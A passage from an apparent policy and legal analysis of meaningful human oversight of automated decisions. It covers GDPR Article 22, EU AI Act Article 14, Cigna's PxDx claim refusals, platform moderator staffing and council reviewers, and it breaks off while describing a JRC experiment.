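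In the ICO's report *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), Keith Rosser, who chairs the Better Hiring Institute, welcomed the report as "employer-centred" and thought that AI could hinder fair and fast hiring as easily as help it. Members of trade bodies were more worried about transparency. In workshops with the ICO, some doubted that the public understands automated decisions well enough for an explanation to mean much. Candidates who know how a tool works may also be able to game it. The ICO answers that employers can describe how they use a tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist without revealing details that candidates could exploit.

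At a round table organised by the ICO, trade unions and civil society groups argued that employers should routinely monitor and report on aggregated data rather than focus on whether they had treated specific people fairly. This usefully corrects the ICO's candidate-by-candidate principle, because a manager who reads every application may never notice that the software gives women over fifty an average of eight points less, which a comparison of the groups would reveal. But aggregated data can't show whether a particular woman should have had an interview. The ICO asks employers for both kinds of check and suggests that they consider monthly bias reviews.

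Members of the public in the ICO's research generally accepted software that filters CVs. They were warier of online behavioural assessments, and many wanted to know when employers use such tools and how the tools produce their results.

### The European enforcement action of 2027

EU authorities will soon examine the same practices under a stricter law. On 10 November 2026, according to the CNIL, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. The EDPB announced that the action will concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions by AI. Under its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, national authorities choose a subject each year and work on it with an agreed method. Earlier subjects include the right to erasure and public bodies' use of cloud services.

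The authorities will look at tools that screen candidates. They will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, which lets a rejected candidate ask how the software reached its result. The action is due to start in 2027. Authorities join voluntarily, so a recruiter's chances of being examined may depend on the country.

An EU employer with a red, amber and green system is at greater legal risk than a British one, because it also needs one of Article 22's exceptions. Many of the British employers relied on consent or a contract as their legal basis for using candidates' data, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. Someone who wants a job can hardly refuse consent freely. Under the 2018 guidelines, the contract exception may cover an automated first sift of 10,000 applications, but a company that receives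 200 would probably need people to read them.

Even that may not be enough if the recruiter nearly always follows the fit score and courts extend the SCHUFA ruling to recruitment. The coming inspections give employers more reason to want that question settled.

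## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU employers that screen candidates with AI will have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act as well as Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and managing workers, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, even if an employee makes every decision herself. It will apply to hiring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027.

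Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose suitable people to oversee it and to support them.

### What the five paragraphs require

The first of five paragraphs in *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the official text, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A tool whose scores nobody can interpret or change would probably breach this rule even before an employer used it.

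Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider should therefore not rely on human overseers to make up for a badly built system.

Paragraph 2 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which matters in recruitment. The British regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at candidates with low scores. If a provider instructs recruiters to read every application, a recruiter who skips those with low scores is using the tool outside its stated conditions. But the provider can easily foresee that some recruiters will do this, so it should not be able to defend a poor design by pointing to its instructions.

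Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions;
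- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a border gate that compares a traveller's face only with the photo in her passport does not count as remote biometric identification, but a gate that also searches a criminal database does.

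The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. As with Uber's two fraud reviewers, the second check helps much less if both people rely on the same evidence, such as one blurred picture.

EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so the waiver could remove much of the requirement's effect.

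### How provider and deployer divide the work

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and a hotel chain uses it to fill 20 traineeships that 800 people have applied for. The tool is high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In tests, the software company noticed that the tool tends to underrate people with career breaks.

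The software company must make oversight possible before it sells the tool. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that Article 26(2) requires the hotel chain to assign oversight to a recruiter with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give her the necessary support. The measures in the table are examples, and the Act does not prescribe any of them.

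| The recruiter must be able to | The software company could provide | The hotel chain could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and monitor it | A warning about career breaks and the test results behind it | Training on this weakness and regular checks of the scores |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV before the score | Performance targets that don't reward speed alone |
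| Interpret the score | A list of what raised or lowered it | A recruiter who knows which of these things matter in a hotel |
| Disregard or reverse the score | A control for moving a candidate up or down | Authority to use it without asking a manager |
| Stop the tool | A way to switch off scoring and keep the applications | Permission to do so and a plan for reading CVs without scores |

The recruiter depends on both companies. If the software company never mentions career breaks, the hotel chain can't train her to look out for them. But the software company has little influence over her working day. DLA Piper observes that deployers control how much time reviewers have, how the organisation measures their productivity and what happens when they disagree with the system. If the hotel chain gives her one eight-hour day for all 800 applications, she has 36 seconds for each, however well the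 software company designed the screen.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) specifies how much time overseers should have or, apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, how many overseers a deployer needs. One can reasonably read "necessary support" as including enough time, but an employer could also read it as meaning only a help desk and a manual. The Platform Work Directive is clearer, because it requires platforms to have enough staff and protects overseers from dismissal for doing their job.

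Some deployers must also describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. This could reveal an unrealistic workload in advance if the authority reading the assessment asks how many cases and staff there will be.

### Oversight when a person decides anyway

A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person really make it. Under the AI Act, however, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which a reviewer does not change. The hotel chain's tool therefore needs human oversight whether the recruiter reads all 800 CVs or the software rejects most applicants itself.

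The Commission gives the example of software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but in practice the labels heavily influence which candidates advance. The software is high-risk, and having a nominal reviewer does not exempt the provider or the employer from the Act's duties.

In other respects the AI Act covers less than Article 22. It applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output, and the Commission accepts that some automated decision-making software does not meet this definition. Simple software that rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside a question about work permits may well fall outside the Act. Article 22 can still apply to the rejection because it is not limited to AI systems.

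Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the overseer's capacity to intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a particular decision. Suppose the hotel chain lets the tool reject 500 applicants with scores below 40. A well-trained supervisor watches a dashboard, reads 25 of the rejected applications, and can reverse any rejection or switch off the tool. This oversight might satisfy Article 14 if it is enough for the risks involved. But nobody has considered the other 475 applicants, so under the 2018 guidelines their rejections are solely automated.

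Effective oversight of hiring under Article 14 probably does not require someone to read every application. Paragraph 5 expressly prohibits deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a result until two people have confirmed it, but lawmakers included no rule requiring even one person to confirm the rejection of a job application.

Conversely, a recruiter might read all 800 CVs thoroughly but use a tool that does not explain its scores and comes with no information about its weaknesses. Her decisions would probably fall outside Article 22, provided she did not draw strongly on the scores, but the software company would still breach Article 14.

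### Compliance with Article 14 as evidence

Complying with Article 14 does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act states that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions that have no bearing on Article 22. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, reworded this paragraph but kept that principle. An employer therefore cannot argue that it has complied with the GDPR simply because its software meets the AI Act's requirements.

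Compliance with the Act could still help an employer prove that a person was meaningfully involved. Article 26(2) and the 2018 guidelines both require competence and authority, so the same training records and job descriptions are relevant to each. However, these records show only that the recruiter could have changed the outcome. To show that she considered a particular candidate, the employer needs evidence from that case, such as her notes.

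Evidence that an employer failed to comply would probably carry more weight. If the hotel chain never trained the recruiter and did not let her depart from a score, it could hardly claim that she made the decisions.

Data protection authorities may also find it easier to obtain such evidence. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law can request documentation from the authority that supervises AI systems. If necessary, that authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer. These public bodies presumably include data protection authorities. If so, the AP could compare the software company's account of how recruiters should use the tool with what the hotel chain does. The Amsterdam courts had no comparable outside description of how Uber's risk team was supposed to work.

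In its draft guidelines on systems for managing workers, the European Commission considers a system to be intended to make decisions if a human formally takes them but relies significantly on its output. An employer whose recruiter nearly always follows the score would therefore be using a high-risk system, which the Act allows if the employer meets its requirements. The SCHUFA ruling rests on a similar idea. If courts extend it to employers' own tools, the same reliance could make the decision unlawful under the GDPR unless an exception applies.

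### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with one of the listed uses is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. According to the Commission's draft, a system qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
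- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

The exemption frees both the provider and the deployer from their duties for high-risk systems. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, many organisations have looked to the exemption to avoid high-risk status. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but Parliament and the member states kept it in simplified form.

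Providers therefore have an incentive to understate what their software does, whereas Article 22 gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their human reviewers do. A company could describe the same recruiter as the person who decides in both cases.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot obtain the exemption merely by requiring human involvement or by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. The Commission assesses the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision. A supervisory authority can fine a provider that it finds has misclassified its system to avoid the Act's duties.

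The exemption is much narrower than its list of conditions suggests, mainly because the Act always treats a system with a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people. The hotel chain's tool does this, since its CV score uses personal data to evaluate someone's suitability for a job. It therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, even if the software company calls the score a "reading aid".

The exemption may still apply to tools that organise applications without scoring them. The Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search, but not software that uses a recruiter's criteria to find matching profiles online and in CV databases and produce a shortlist.

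The difference between these two tools can be small in practice. If the recruiter searches 800 CVs for reception experience, the database might return 240 results, twenty to a page. She reads three pages and never sees the other 180 people, so the order matters even if the database lists applications by date and has not evaluated anyone. If it lists them by "relevance", it is ranking candidates. The final guidelines should address how exempt databases may order results, because a provider could otherwise sell a ranking tool as a search function.

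An employer can also use an exempt tool for a purpose its provider did not intend. If the hotel chain automatically rejected the 560 applicants who did not appear in the search results, the rejections would be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The chain might then take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, since Article 25 of that Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

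The exemption for software that detects patterns in decisions is the only place where the quality of human review directly affects a system's status. A public office might use such software to find cases where an official has departed from earlier decisions in similar cases. The Commission would allow the office to reconsider such a case, but only after a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review of both the evidence behind the original assessment and the software's result. The condition seems sensible, though a provider that assesses its own product before selling it can hardly know how carefully its customers will conduct these reviews.

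### Criticism of the duty to enable awareness

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, and requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. It also argues that the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce.

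The CV example shows why enforcement is difficult. The software company could display the sentence "Do not rely on this score alone" above every application. An inspector could verify that the sentence is there, but not whether the recruiter still notices it after the two hundredth CV. Even if she does, she may follow the score because she lacks the time to form her own view. Knowing about a bias does not ensure that a person can resist it, but Article 14 expressly requires only that providers enable awareness.

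One can reply that paragraph 4 is only part of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider whose interface encourages recruiters to accept every score arguably breaches it, even if the screen shows a warning. The hotel chain must also assign a competent recruiter and support her. Together, these provisions address both design and context.

This reply is more convincing about design than about context. An authority can ask the software company why the score appears in large red figures above the CV, and whether it tried an alternative. The hotel chain's duty mostly concerns the recruiter's qualifications, and she can be competent, trained and fully authorised but still have only 36 seconds per application. Unless authorities interpret "support" to include working conditions, the criticism of the Act's focus on providers is justified.

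Lawmakers could instead have required companies to keep automation bias below a certain level. That would have been more ambitious but hard to apply, because a recruiter who agrees with a good tool 98 times in 100 may not be biased at all. Someone would have to know which recommendations were wrong to tell whether the recruiter was biased.

### How to test whether oversight is effective

Article 14 does not define "effectively". The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies that measure how well oversight works.

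An inspector with a checklist can establish within an hour that the CV tool has an override control and a manual that mentions career breaks. A study of whether recruiters catch the tool's errors would take much longer. The software company might take 200 old applications, give 20 of them a badly wrong score, and ask recruiters to assess all 200. If the recruiters correct five of the 20, they have caught a quarter of the errors. This result is far better evidence of how well oversight works than the existence of a control, but the Act sets no pass mark to compare it with.

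A study by the software company would also have limited value for the hotel chain. Recruiters who know they are being tested and have a whole week will probably catch more errors than one recruiter with a single day. Paragraph 3 partly solves this by letting the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The software company could state that its results hold only if recruiters spend at least three minutes on each CV. For 800 applications, that takes 40 hours, a full working week. A provider that sets such a condition may lose customers to one that doesn't, so such conditions will probably become common only if authorities or standards require them.

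The Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standardisation organisations, to make its requirements more precise. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply. A standard on human oversight could therefore determine in practice whether providers need a checklist or a study. The standards are late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one of the main reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

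The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

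These guidelines also cover only classification. The European Commission intends to issue further guidelines on the requirements themselves. Under the amended Act, these must cover Articles 14 and 26, among others, but lawmakers set no deadline for them. The Commission does have a deadline of 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits together with EU product legislation.

The EDPB and EDPS announced in January 2026 that the data protection authorities and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In June, IAPP expected a first draft soon and thought the final version might follow by the end of the year. Employers would benefit if the guidelines stated plainly that having a stop button does not by itself make a supervisor meaningfully involved in each decision.

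A company can use the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention, although it is addressed to EU institutions. According to DLA Piper, the checklist covers matters that Article 14 leaves open, such as decision logs, appeals and investigations into the causes of failures. It also suggests indicators such as override frequency and error-detection rates. The error-detection rate is more informative than the override frequency, but a company has to find the errors its reviewers missed to calculate it.

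### The postponement and the older systems

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates shortly before the first. A separate proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26(2) apply from |
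|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

IAPP reports that more than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. Their argument was reasonable, because a software company that redesigns its product before the standards exist may have to redesign it again. But the delay also postpones the training and authority that overseers should have, and an employer hardly needs a technical standard to let its recruiter disregard a score.

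The AI Act's general training duty, known as AI literacy, has applied since February 2025, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, this duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring the hotel chain to train its recruiter. After that, the stricter Article 26(2) will require the person in charge of oversight to have the necessary competence.

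The wait may be much longer for older systems. The new rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that this depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. If the software company sells its first CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting Article 14, and the employers that use it will not have to comply with Article 26(2).

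This gives providers a reason to release products shortly before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible. Few will be able to avoid changes for long, because job requirements change and customers expect improvements. Providers and authorities will probably disagree about whether retraining a model on newer CVs is a significant change. If it isn't, a tool could remain outside the Act for years.

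Public authorities and their suppliers must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed. A public employment service that ranks job seekers with older software will therefore have to provide for proper oversight by then. A hotel chain with equally old hiring software may never have to under the Act, and its rejected candidates will still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR.

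## Who does the reviewing, and with how much time

From December 2027, Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require organisations that use AI for hiring or credit scoring to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time per case for these uses, and organisations rarely publish either figure.

Some reviewers are hiring managers who check scores between other tasks, while others are specialists, such as Uber's risk team in Krakow or doctors whom an insurer employs to assess claims. Outsiders learn about their work mostly from company statements, leaked documents and lawsuits. Independent surveys of these jobs are hard to find. For example, the background-checking company's survey that the ICO cites gave a figure for how many recruiters automate rejections, but none for reviewers' training or workload. The largest online platforms are a partial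 exception, because EU law requires them to publish staffing figures.

### Sixty-three seconds per rejection

Suppose a company's software rejects 2,400 applications a day, and six reviewers check the rejections before the company sends them out. If each reviewer works seven hours without a break, the team has 42 hours a day, or 63 seconds per case. In that time a reviewer can compare one figure with one document, but she can hardly read an application and work out why the software rejected it. To give each case ten minutes, the company would need 58 reviewers.

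An average can hide large differences, though. Each reviewer has 400 cases a day. If she spends ten seconds on each of 370 obvious ones, such as applicants without a licence that the job requires, she has almost twelve minutes for each of the other 30. This is sensible if she can recognise the difficult cases herself. If she relies on the software's score to choose them, the applicants with the lowest scores get ten seconds each, even when the score is wrong.

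The override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the reviewers reversed 12 of the 2,400 rejections, or 0.5 per cent. If 5 per cent of the rejections were wrong, there were 120 errors, and the reviewers caught at most a tenth of them. If only 12 were wrong, they may have caught every one.

| Wrong rejections | What the reviewers reverse | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12 wrong rejections | 0.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
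| 120 | 12 rejections picked at random | 0.5 per cent | About 0.5 per cent on average |
| 12 | All 12 wrong rejections | 0.5 per cent | 100 per cent |

To find out which row describes its team, the company has to learn how many of the confirmed rejections were wrong. An experienced colleague could re-examine a random sample of 200. She would expect to find about nine errors if the first row applies and none if the last row does. At twenty minutes per file, this takes about 67 hours, which a company with six full-time reviewers can spare now and then. The method works best if the criteria are definite. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether a candidate deserved an interview, and then nobody can say for certain that the rejection was an error.

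### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal Cigna documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses. Software checks claims against the list and flags those that don't match. A medical director, a doctor employed by the company, then signs the refusals in batches. Former employees said that the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one recalled that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

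Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, about a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. In that time, the doctors could have given five minutes each to only 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent, and no time to the rest. Giving every claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 85 full-time doctors over two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, acknowledged that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

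The reviewers were qualified, senior doctors. One had been a medical director at Cigna for over thirty years and refused more than 63,000 claims in two months. Another refused 121,000. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica's figures count only refusals, so they don't show how often doctors overrode the software, but a doctor who never opens the file has little reason to do so.

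Cigna had a financial reason to keep the review short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a cheap test had cost Cigna less than refusing it. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse some 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Individual reviews at $200 each would have wiped out that saving. Refusing these claims through PxDx saved money only because the doctors spent almost no time on them.

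Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so lack of time alone does not explain the mistake.

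Appeals cannot show how many of the refusals that went unappealed were wrong. In a later letter to Cigna, the US representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed to the company's refusals to authorise procedures in advance. ProPublica reported that about 80 per cent of those that were appealed were overturned. She suggested that PxDx might likewise be making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. That is possible, but PxDx is a different process, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

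### What Cigna says its doctors do

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster. It said PxDx denies nobody treatment, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes the company as saying that most patients pay nothing extra even if it refuses the claim, and that neither AI nor an algorithm powers the process. Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

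Cigna gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. It said that a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approves the refusal only if she agrees that the service was unnecessary. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another in the filing. It argued that its doctors can work efficiently because they rely on policies that already reflect the medical literature.

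Cigna's best argument is that when a policy clearly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor needs little time to confirm that the test and diagnosis codes don't match. But software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who only repeats the comparison adds nothing. She could contribute by noticing that a medical practice had entered the wrong code, or that a patient had symptoms the code doesn't capture, but she would need the patient's file to do that.

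Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI, so it would matter little whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. A European insurer would also have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data, because claims contain health data.

### The lawsuits over PxDx

Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They relied partly on their insurance plans, under which a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary. They also cited a California statute that, as they read it, allows only a licensed physician who is competent in the clinical issues to refuse care as unnecessary.

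Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in March 2025. Courthouse News reported that he rejected the argument that Cigna had kept its promise because its doctors operate the algorithm. He found that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His conclusion was based on a contract, but it is much the same as that of the 2018 European guidelines on token involvement.

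On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about how long the doctors took. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) explains why three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. They suspected that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but had no evidence. Like the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, they depended on the company's records to show how it had made the decision.

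The case has since narrowed but is continuing. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff, leaving two who want to represent a larger class. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, they were to ask the court by 29 October to let the case proceed as a class action. Trial is set for 30 November 2027. By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, partly for use in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. If the case reaches trial, this material could establish what the doctors saw on their screens and how long they looked.

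NFP, an insurance broker, wrote in its commentary on the California ruling that a number of state legislatures were considering rules for AI in coverage decisions. The plaintiffs cite a rule that reserves refusals for licensed physicians. Since Cigna's medical directors are doctors, a rule like that would help patients only if courts also required the doctors to assess each claim.

### What online platforms have to publish

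The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has produced a rare public record of reviewers. Platforms employ these reviewers, called moderators, to decide whether posts, videos and accounts break the law or the platform's own rules. Many of these decisions are too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but closing an account that someone relies on for a living is much like deactivating a driver's account.

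Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. Software alone may still remove a post, so a person need be involved only if the user complains. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to report how many human moderators they have for each official language.

TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 lists 3,738 moderators for the EU, according to Social Media Today. That is 64 more than in the previous half-year, but 41 per cent fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1 per cent of them automatically, without human review. Drecksler (2026) reported in an e-commerce newsletter that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has cut its moderators in the EU from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly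 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI. All these figures are the companies' own.

These figures do not show how long moderators spent on each item, because they leave out the total number of items examined. The remaining 5.9 per cent of TikTok's removals come to about 6.1 million, or some 1,640 per moderator. That is thirteen a day over 125 working days, which would allow more than half an hour for each. But moderators also watch videos that they leave online, and some presumably deal with complaints, so the actual time per item could be much shorter.

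A smaller team of moderators may have more time for difficult cases if software takes over the obvious spam, but less if the company cuts staff faster than the software improves.

The breakdown by language is more revealing, since a moderator cannot judge a joke or a threat that she doesn't understand. For the first half of 2024, TikTok reported six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian and none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (Kroet, 2024). If the six Estonian moderators each worked forty hours a week, they provided 240 hours of work to cover the 168 hours in a week. An average of about 1.4 were therefore on duty at any time, before allowing for holidays and illness. TikTok said that it covered at least one official language of every member state, which is compatible with having no moderators for Maltese because English is also official in Malta.

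Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common reporting template. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, they must give the number of moderators, with in-house staff shown separately, and the number of decisions they upheld or reversed after complaints. The European Commission says they must also report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. These figures help, but a low share of successful complaints, like a low override rate, may mean either that the first decisions were good or that nobody looked properly the second time. A headcount by language also leaves out where the moderators work, how experienced they are and how many cases they must close in an hour.

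The reports contain errors too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports under the new template with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. It covers eight large social media platforms and 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. Every platform had problems with consistency and completeness, and some supplied contradictory information because they used different procedures for the reports and the database.

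Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as solely automated in their reports, but did not label the corresponding decisions in the database as fully automated. Meta also warned in its report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services because of "process and/or product limitations" (Meta, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't yet rely on these figures to establish how often a person took part in a decision.

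### Officers who review for London's councils

Local councils have no comparable duty to report on their reviewers. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's boroughs, began studying these reviewers in March 2025. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes a trend of councils designating an officer as the "human in the loop" for an AI system. The officer, usually someone who already works in the service concerned, corrects or approves the system's output or uses it to make a decision.

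LOTI worried that such an officer might lack the skills or time to do this well, or might have performance targets that discourage her from looking closely. The council might also never define what it expects of her, making it hard to hold her to any standard. LOTI thought it could be unfair to make frontline staff liable for a system's mistakes, and feared that councils would buy riskier software because they believed an officer's review made it safe. LOTI raised these concerns at the start of a project, drew them largely from academic literature, and gave no figures on how common the problems are.

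The report that followed in January 2026 doesn't supply them either. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), which the law firm wrote for London Councils, is a guide to the law as it stood on 1 January. It considers four ways in which people might review a council's AI:

- an officer gives feedback while the system is in training;
- a board or a procurement team decides which tools to use;
- an officer checks the system's outputs in the course of her work and corrects errors;
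- a resident tells the council that an output is wrong.

Only the officer who checks outputs could be meaningfully involved in a decision about an individual before it takes effect. A council might truthfully count all four as human oversight and still have no one checking the output in a particular case.

Shoosmiths infers from the UK GDPR that organisations have a duty to train their reviewers and assess the quality of their work. Even if a flawed review technically satisfied the rules on automated decisions, the firm thinks it would probably fall short of the general duty to demonstrate compliance. A council would therefore have to check some of a reviewer's decisions as well as appoint one, and budget time for those checks. The guide does not indicate how much time to allow.

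The guide also raises a question that could greatly affect staffing. When a resident asks for human intervention, it is unclear whether an officer must decide the case again or may just check the data and rerun the software. If a housing application contains the wrong number of children, checking and rerunning may fix the mistake within minutes. But if the data are correct and the resident objects to how the software weighed them, rerunning it will produce the same result. A council that plans its staffing around the quicker method would then have nobody free to reconsider the decision.

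## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Laws that require meaningful human involvement assume that a person with the authority, information and time to change an outcome will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people biased or faulty recommendations and recording what they decide. Participants could overrule any recommendation, an authority many real reviewers lack. Some overruled the software constantly, but its recommendations still made their decisions more biased.

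### Professionals who knew the software discriminated

In the summer of 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an online experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, then received money from a lender and decided how much to repay. The professionals later chose which applicants to hire to add up numbers or which to lend to, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

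Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

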